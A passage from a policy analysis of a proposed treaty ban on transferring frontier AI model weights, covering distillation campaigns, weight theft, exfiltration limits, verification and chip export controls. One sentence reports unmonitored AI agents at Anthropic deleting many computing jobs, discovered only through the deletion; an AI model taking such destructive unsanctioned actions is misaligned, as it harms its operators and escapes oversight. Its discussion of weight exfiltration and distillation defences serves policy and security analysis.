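The exemption for public weights matters more the better public models are when the parties adopt the ban. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, rates the open-weight GLM-5.3 as highly as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only by invitation. That rating is probably too high, since Epoch AI found GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If drafters also copied the US and Chinese exclusions for published models, the ban would miss more with every newly published model.

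A release of model weights from a country outside the treaty would be visible to anyone but would not violate the treaty. This gap would be very large if China did not join. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. Chinese models had more weekly use there than American ones for 19 straight weeks up to early September, and four of the five most used models were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers shop around and probably favour cheap models, so Chinese models' share of all AI use is likely to be smaller.

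The amendment also does not cover engineers who emigrate without taking any files. A treaty could close this gap only by restricting where people may work, which few democracies would accept.

Sales of companies are easier to control because a government can block one before it closes, but it is hard to find out who really controls the buyer. A government can also undo a sale afterwards, as China did with Manus, but this does not recover any copies of the weights that the buyer made while it had access to the servers.

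### Distillation through hosted access

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the six had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies often used resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

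China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. It also countered that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

Chen and Li, who write for the state-run Global Times, complain that the advisory provides no evidence. That is too harsh, because the advisory names the models and the skills copied from them, but some of its details are doubtful. It dates DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list of models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. It also says Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available only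 briefly before 1 July 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in training, but is unlikely to have used them for most of it.

Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports both views and adds that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

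Better evidence comes from what happened when American companies made distillation harder. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of more effective safeguards, according to one unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That month it released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagships. Distillation therefore seems to save Chinese developers months of work and a lot of money, but it probably does not explain most of their progress.

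Even a modest amount of distillation, or training a system on another model's outputs, can partly defeat the purpose of a transfer ban because it does not require a copy of the model's weights. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

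Providers can detect large campaigns. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. That averages fewer than 700 per account, so the pattern is visible mainly across accounts. Signs include round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and many accounts that behave alike, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

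Small projects are much harder to spot. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. At the rate per account in Anthropic's case, eight accounts could collect 5,000 answers. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts.

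Providers can also make their answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning, and a smaller model rewrites much of the text that Fable 5 produces between steps of a task. Models that Anthropic trained on the protected transcripts improved clearly less at coding and cyber tasks, while results in biology were mixed. The company describes these defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass, according to ai.rud.is.

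A treaty could close the legal gap by forbidding the organised collection of a covered model's outputs to train another model. Some agreement may be possible. In talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use ends and organised collection begins. But the evidence of a violation would be in the provider's account records, so often only the American company making the accusation could supply it.

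### Theft and security levels

The amendment would bar a party's spies from stealing covered weights, because parties may not make or accept a transfer. It would not directly bind criminals or non-parties. Its security standard covers only copies that a developer keeps abroad, so drafters should extend it to copies kept at home.

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights set out five levels of security. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. Level 4 is meant to stop routine operations by the leading cyber powers, and level 5 their highest-priority operations. According to a passage quoted in Blockchain News, RAND considered level 5 "currently not possible" and expected it to require government help.

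Two and a half years later, the leading developers are still far from that. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic placed sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new methods outside the scope of its protections, and added that no frontier developer could stop them.

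Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that since spring the company has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A spokesperson said the company had also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to the Israeli news site ynet. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, would go further by isolating systems from outside networks and tightening employees' access. These measures could slow development, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

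This creates a problem for the exception that lets developers run covered weights on servers in other member countries. If the annex required level 4, neither company could use the exception. If it required level 3, the treaty would approve sites from which a capable government could steal weights. A standard that started at level 3 and rose to level 4 by a fixed date would at least give developers a reason to invest in security.

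A ban might also make theft more common. Anthropic argues in its risk report that closing other ways of extracting a model's abilities increases the incentive to steal its weights, and a ban on sales would close one more. A stolen copy would also be less restricted than the public product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, and Fable's stricter filters run outside the model, so a stolen copy of either would lack them.

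The Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have taken either company's models. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies often discover intrusions late or by accident. In April 2026 contractors used a stolen key to reach Mythos Preview and had access to it for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out, and they did not reach the weights. In another case, one of several unmonitored AI agents at Anthropic deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Copying weights leaves the original files in place, so a theft might not be noticed this way.

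### Detecting a copy in transit

The best chance of catching a copy is as it leaves the data centre. Anthropic listed limits on outbound bandwidth among its protections in May 2025, and AI for Less Suffering quotes the company as saying that these limits make the size of the weights a security advantage.

Suppose a data centre sends users 100,000 tokens of text a second. At about four bytes per token, that is 3.2 megabits per second, so inspectors could cap outbound traffic at 4 megabits per second. If a thief used 5 percent of the permitted traffic to smuggle out a two-terabyte copy of the weights, the transfer would take about two and a half years, or half that if the thief first compressed the weights to half a byte per parameter. Public models would probably have overtaken the stolen model by then.

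Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a similar limit to restrict training. The chips in a group of, say, 128 would have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could answer text queries but could not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to a developer's code, though inspectors would need physical access. The slow connection would also make stealing a copy of the model's weights take longer.

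Bandwidth limits have some weaknesses. Services that produce video need far more outbound capacity than text services. Developers also have to send weights to new data centres, and since this traffic is normally encrypted, an inspector can measure its volume but not read its contents. Each declared transfer therefore needs a recipient who confirms what arrived. Someone can also carry the weights out on a storage device, so inspectors would have to watch doors and equipment as well as cables.

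A company's own controls protect it from thieves, but a treaty also has to deal with a company or government that wants to transfer the weights. Either could raise the limit on outgoing data, so inspectors would need their own meters, in tamper-evident housings, at every site that holds the weights.

### Detecting a copied model in use

Whether investigators can detect a transferred copy in use depends on how the recipient runs it. If the recipient sells access to the model, investigators can send it questions and compare its answers with the original's. Similar answers would not prove a transfer of weights, because a model trained on Claude's answers, a process called distillation, may also sound like Claude. If the recipient uses the model only inside a military network, investigators have no answers to compare.

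Inspectors could instead check the computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into confirming that declared uses of AI chips are accurate and confirming that there are no undeclared ones. For example, a data centre operator declares that it ran a permitted model and keeps a record of its work. Inspectors rerun a random sample of that work on computers that both sides trust. If the operator had secretly run a stolen model, the outputs should differ by more than the small variations normal in computing. Inspectors then check, for instance from power use, that the declared work accounts for all the chips' time.

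Rerunning the sample requires a copy of the permitted model on the trusted computers, so verification would itself involve transferring weights. The amendment allows testing at a secure site if the evaluator takes nothing away, and this exception would have to cover routine inspections too. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance on its own. They designed the layers for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The table adds physical inspections and limits on outbound traffic, with an assessment of how well each method would suit a transfer ban.

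| Method | Copy leaving a site | Copied model running | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of declared sites | Might find removed storage devices | Only with access to records | Available now |
| Meters on outbound traffic | Yes, if the copy goes by network | No | Companies use them; a version that rivals trust needs work |
| Security features built into chips | Little help | Yes, on chips with secure logs | Some exist, but states could probably bypass them |
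| Taps on data passing between chips | Little help | Yes, at declared sites | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | No | Only as a check on declared work | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Yes, if someone talks | Yes, if someone talks | Nearly ready |
| Staff interviews | Perhaps | Perhaps | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Sometimes | Sometimes | Exists |

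Better technology will not close the gap completely. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running one copy for a small group of analysts may take only a single server. Such a server would fall far below the scale that the six layers cover, and it could sit in an undeclared building. A recipient serving millions of customers would need far more chips and be much easier to find.

The two studies differ somewhat in how soon the technical methods could be ready. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one type of secure monitoring device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but they expected most of the methods to need years of research. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every obstacle they identified, but many of the devices did not yet exist and nobody had seriously tried to defeat them. A ban that took effect in 2027 would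 have to rely mainly on inspections and people.

### Secret transfers by a party's own government

Suppose a member government decides to give a covered model to an ally's armed forces. It orders the developer to make one copy, an official carries it abroad, and the ally runs it on a few servers at a military base. This plainly violates the amendment, but the original is still in place, the outbound traffic looks normal, and inspectors cannot enter the base.

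Such a transfer would probably come to light only through people who know about it, either because they report it or because a foreign intelligence service learns of it from them. The risk of exposure therefore depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose that each of them has a 1 percent chance of revealing the secret in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is over 99 percent if 500 people know, as in a large training project, but about 10 percent if only ten do. A government can also choose ten people for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues likewise expect the value of whistleblowing to depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

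A whistleblower programme would therefore be better at catching a company that sells weights against its government's wishes than a government that transfers them itself. The company's staff could report to their own authorities without betraying their country. To catch government transfers, the treaty would need to give whistleblowers a channel to the technical body and promise them asylum in another member state, though a government planning to cheat could still obstruct both.

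### Responses to a violation

Nobody can prove that every copy of a file has been deleted, so responses to a weight transfer have to limit further spread, reduce the harm from the copy or penalize the violator.

Sanctions are the most familiar penalty. In July 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation crossed into theft. Suppliers need a licence to send US-controlled goods to companies on the Entity List. Z.ai was added to the list in January 2025. The listing may well have slowed the company, but Z.ai has since released some of the world's best open-weight models.

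Governments can slow the spread of a leaked file by making download sites remove it and cloud companies refuse to run it. Providers can also cut the violator off from hosted models. That hurts a company whose programmers depend on Claude or GPT, but matters less to one that has just acquired the weights of an equally good model.

Cutting off computing power affects a developer's next model more than the copied one. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for certain overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Some operators that already provide these services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. That is a severe penalty for a developer, but the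 United States already restricts computing for other reasons, so it can threaten a treaty violator only with the loss of whatever access remains.

The law of treaties also lets parties suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach. Under trade agreements, this often means retaliating in kind, such as answering a tariff with a tariff. That makes little sense for model weights. If Beijing secretly sent a dangerous model to a third country, Washington would gain nothing by letting American companies publish theirs, and could not recall them once the dispute ended.

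The parties can do more to limit the harm. If they know which model was stolen, its developer can give software makers and hospitals access to it so they can find and fix the flaws it could be used to exploit. This works even when nobody knows who took the copy, so the duty to report a theft within 36 hours would be useful even with no punishment attached. Companies may hesitate to report a theft if doing so exposes them to penalties, so the treaty should punish concealment more heavily than poor security.

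### Deterrence when attribution is slow

A company considering a forbidden sale will compare what it would earn with the penalty and the chance of getting caught. If the sale would bring in $200 million and the chance of getting caught is 5 percent, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion to deter the sale. Few courts would impose such a fine, but prison sentences for executives and the loss of government contracts could make the total penalty almost as severe. Companies are probably the easiest violators to deter, if their own government wants to enforce the ban.

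Governments are harder to deter because nobody can fine or imprison them and they can dispute the evidence for years. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025. Bessent threatened sanctions 18 months later, and the detailed advisory followed in September 2026. By then several generations of Chinese models had come out. Public models are about seven months behind closed ones, so a stolen model would lose most of its advantage long before a process this slow ended.

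Deterrence can work even when attribution is slow, because a government that gains a seven-month advantage may still regret it if it loses access to chips for five years. But the threat has to remain credible after the model has become ordinary, when other governments may prefer to save a summit or a trade deal rather than punish the violation. A body that can reach a verdict also helps. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself, so enforcement against either would depend on what the other was willing to do alone.

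The parties could avoid part of this problem by punishing conduct that is easier to prove. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. Under a ban on weight transfers, the parties could agree in advance to stop computing supplies 30 days after a government turns away inspectors, removes a traffic meter or fails to account for a declared copy, even if nobody can prove where the weights went.

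## How do weight controls compare with chip export controls?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there is much more evidence about chip controls than about weight controls. Both are meant to limit who can use powerful AI, but chips are physical products that very few companies can make, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them.

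| Test | Chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | One dominant designer, one leading manufacturer and one maker of the most advanced machines | Perhaps a dozen leading developers, then anyone with a copy |
| Ease of copying | Very hard, even for a large state | Minutes |
| Ease of detection | Easy for large data centres, hard for a few servers | Hard in transit, harder afterwards |
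| Cost of one leak | A little more computing for one recipient | The whole model, possibly for everyone |
| How long a control keeps its effect | Years | About seven months for a given ability |
| Who bears the cost | Chip companies, data-centre operators and buyers in restricted countries | Developers, especially of open models, and foreign users |
| Reversing a control that was too strict | Sales can resume, but a rival industry may remain | Easy |
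| Reversing a control that was too loose | Partly, since chips age and inspectors can find large stocks | Impossible after publication |

### Why chips are easier to control

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. It relies on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the logic chip and feeds it data.

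A government that can block any one of these stages can hold back the finished chip. ASML does not sell its EUV machines to China, so China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to use older ones. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, according to Epoch AI. About 26 percent of SMIC's chips at that level work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, according to an estimate Heffernan quotes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

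Someone who steals a chip design still needs a factory to make the chips, whereas stolen weights are already the finished product. One upload of a model can therefore supply every user who has suitable hardware, while a smuggler who gets 1,000 chips into China adds only slightly to the country's computing power and has to smuggle again to add more.

A chip control remains effective as long as the target cannot make comparable chips. Epoch AI expects this to be true of China until at least 2030. A control on a particular model's weights loses most of its value once public models catch up. But a chip control takes longer to work, because it does not affect chips the target already has.

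Chip controls and weight controls also affect different companies. Customers with headquarters in China still accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or about 8 percent, in the three months to late July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Stricter chip controls could therefore cost Nvidia a lot, while a ban on weight transfers would cost it little directly. Such a ban would mainly hurt developers that publish their models or want to run them abroad.

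### What chip controls have achieved

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Researchers usually measure this computing power in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million much more powerful chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power.

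Memory is currently the main constraint on Huawei's chip production. Half of its 2026 chips probably use a slower kind of memory because Chinese factories make too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The gap also shows in the computing power of individual data centres. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.1 million, so Horinger has about 7 percent as much computing power.

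| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |

Huawei gets about 40 percent as much computing per megawatt and per dollar. To estimate Horinger's size, Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images and inferred the site's electricity use from how much heat that equipment could remove. It then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, and checked the power figure against the site's substation and backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. No similar method can show how many copies of a model a country holds.

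Export controls are only part of the reason Chinese AI companies have fewer chips than American ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, so they would probably buy fewer chips even without the controls.

Chinese models are also much closer to American ones than the difference in computing power suggests. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months. Frontier training computation has grown about fivefold a year, so a 16-fold increase takes about 21 months. The comparison is crude because developers do not spend all their computing power on training, but it suggests that Chinese developers have made up more than a year by other means, probably including better methods, published research and distillation.

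### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total at the time. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The 660,000 would have cost about $20 billion at the price Scher and colleagues use, about $31,000 per H100.

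Some buyers are easy to identify. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American non-profit, lists a contract for four Nvidia A100s at a research institute under China's industry ministry, although the United States had restricted exports of that chip since October 2022. C4ADS describes three main routes: purchases by research institutions, shipments through other Asian countries, and chains of shell companies. It traced $13.4 million of chips through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

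Larger cases are harder to prove. The Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large quantities of Nvidia equipment, over possible smuggling. Megaspeed says its business is legitimate. Tehran Times' *Jensen Huang's exit leaves a much bigger story unexplained* reports that Singapore has been investigating the company since February 2025 and has not finished. It also cites a New York Times report that Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List for more than a year.

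Smuggling on this scale is a serious enforcement failure, but the chip controls still had a large effect even though hundreds of thousands of chips got through. A ban on transferring a particular model could fail completely if a single file got out.

### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies can also rent time on advanced chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. The United States already required a licence to sell such chips to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May, but renting was largely unrestricted. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them rented. Before the new rule, it expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million rented, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews.

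ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's computing power but a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. Their share is higher for training because they sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories could only have rented or smuggled Blackwells.

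The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the centre gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. It also covers companies from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed that also takes account of the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores 15,824, so:

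> 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting more than this amount to a Chinese company, it needs a licence even if its chips arrived lawfully, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers have to ask who the data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. They also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

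A Chinese company could still do a fair amount below the threshold. At the speed and efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 758 H100s could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 15 days. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the largest that Chinese developers are known to have done, would take ten months, and one of 10^26 FLOP would take more than four years. The company could rent from several providers, but data centres that share work count together. The rule therefore restricts large training runs much more than it restricts running finished models, which a company can easily divide among separate sites.

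One provision covers models themselves, requiring a licence to use remote computing to train or supply models for companies from the restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Without this requirement, a Chinese company could have paid a foreign firm to train a model and send it the weights.

According to ChinaTalk, the rule could add about six months to the US lead, but Commerce is unlikely to enforce it. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. The rule gives no criteria for deciding applications and does not clearly cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company might still be able to rent capacity at one in Virginia.

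The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. The issue closely resembles the dispute over whether foreigners' use of Anthropic's hosted models was an export.

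The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, so Commerce can no longer simply revive its control on weights (ECCN 4E091). It would need to issue a new regulation or send more letters to individual companies.

### Do chip controls speed up substitution?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called US chip export controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had given Chinese chip companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. He also said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years, according to SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. Nvidia would profit from looser controls, which is a reason to treat his claims with caution. The drop in market share is weak evidence for his argument, because a ban on selling Nvidia's best chips would reduce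 its share even if its rivals made no progress.

Other evidence supports him better. Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and is on course to nearly double that. Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

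But Huawei's growth depends partly on foreign parts. Epoch AI expects about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and one of Huawei's leading 2025 chips contained logic made by TSMC. Software is another obstacle. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes Chinese software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

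Huang has also argued that China has enough computing power anyway, because it makes many ordinary chips and has the energy to run several times as many AI chips as a rival would need. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that most of those ordinary chips run products such as cars and washing machines and are useless for training a large model. Horinger also suggests that energy is not what holds China back, since Huawei could power more chips there if it had them.

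Supporters of chip controls sometimes overstate their case too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. The article argues more convincingly that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would have provided more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

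The United States partly reopened the Chinese market with its January 2026 rule, which ended the policy of normally refusing licences, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). But in November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large shipments to the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited by Tehran Times. Those chips have about two thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make this year. The Chinese government was willing to go without them, so it evidently puts a high value on protecting its own industry. American controls probably helped persuade it to do so, and lifting them would not necessarily reverse this.

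So far, though, China has lost far more computing power to chip controls than its own chips have replaced, and that will probably remain true until late in the decade. After 2030, China's ability to make up the loss depends on whether Huawei's plan to stack layers of logic works and how quickly China can build its own advanced lithography machines.

Chip controls also affect the design of a weight treaty. Chan told a House committee that China concentrates on efficient models partly because its computing power is limited. A threshold based on training computation is most likely to miss these models, so the tighter the chip controls, the more a transfer ban has to rely on tests of what models can do.

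### Chip tracking in a treaty

National chip controls try to keep chips away from a rival, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its parties keep their chips but require them to show where the chips are. Within 120 days, each party would move every cluster above a set size into declared sites and submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, which it would update every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

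Most of this would be impossible for weights, which have no serial numbers and leave no remains to inspect. But tracking chips gets harder as clusters get smaller. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

The draft nevertheless sets the limit for unmonitored clusters at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster is too large if it exceeds either the computing speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. The speed limit is meant to prevent large training runs, since 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training. The memory limit is also meant to stop developers from spreading training across many small clusters, but it would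 incidentally restrict who could run a leaked model.

### Running a leaked model on 16 chips

Suppose someone leaks a model with two trillion parameters. To run at a useful speed, the model normally has to fit in the memory of the AI chips, because the chips read the weights repeatedly as they produce text.

| Storage per parameter | Memory for the weights | Left over from 1,280 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
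| 16 bits | 4,000 gigabytes | Does not fit |
| 8 bits | 2,000 gigabytes | Does not fit |
| 4 bits | 1,000 gigabytes | 280 gigabytes |

The model also needs working memory. For each conversation it stores some numbers about every token so far, which saves it from processing the whole text again before each new word. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Suppose that the model has 100 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token:

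> 100 × 2,048 bytes ≈ 0.2 megabytes per token

A conversation of 128,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, then takes up about 26 gigabytes. If the software needs 80 of the 280 spare gigabytes, the cluster can handle seven such conversations at once, or about 120 conversations of 8,000 tokens. That capacity is far too small for a public service but plenty for a criminal group or a small team of military analysts.

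Real models may not shrink fourfold when compressed from 16 bits to 4, because compressed files often keep some parameters at higher precision. NVIDIA's 4-bit version of Alibaba's largest open model is only about 2.5 times smaller than the 16-bit original. At that ratio, the leaked model would need 1,600 gigabytes, which is over the limit. Kimi K3, at about 1,400 gigabytes as released, would also exceed it. The limit would exclude some of today's largest open models, but by a small margin that better compression could remove.

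A user could also get around the limit by keeping part of the model in ordinary computer memory, which the limit does not count, and accepting much slower answers. Two groups of 16 chips in different buildings could each hold half of an 8-bit version of the model, with some compression. The draft forbids groups to work together like this, but inspectors might not notice, because the two halves would exchange little data. If each token required 20 kilobytes, a thousand tokens a second would use 160 megabits a second, much less than the 25 gigabits a second at which the draft treats linked machines as a single cluster.

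Existing law is far more permissive than the draft. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre can rent out 47 times as much computing power as the draft's limit before it needs a licence, enough to run 47 copies of the 4-bit model. Chip controls can restrain mainly large-scale use of leaked weights, and only under much stricter rules than any government has adopted.

### When each control works better

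Chip controls are clearly better than weight controls at slowing a rival's training, because a rival that cannot buy American weights can still train its own model if it has the chips. But weight controls address a large gap in chip controls, which is that a rival who receives finished weights doesn't need to train the model at all. xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which would take Horinger's chips about six months if they ran at 40 percent of their peak speed.

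Security and limits on publication matter most for keeping a finished model away from criminals. Criminals may need only a few servers, and the US remote-access rule does not apply to a gang with no connection to China or the other restricted countries. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one such chokepoint, but a poor one for stopping small groups, as the memory example shows.

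Preserving a lead in AI requires both chip controls and weight controls. Chip controls can lengthen the lead over several years, but one published or stolen model can remove much of it in a day. Weight controls prevent that sudden loss but do not stop rivals from developing comparable models themselves.

Chip controls could also give a slow treaty more time to take effect before public models catch up. If the November rule extended the lag of Chinese open models from six and a half months to twelve and a half, an amendment ratified as quickly as New START, which took ten months, could take effect before they caught up. One that took 26 months, like the Kigali Amendment, would still be more than a year late.

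## Would states and developers accept a transfer ban?

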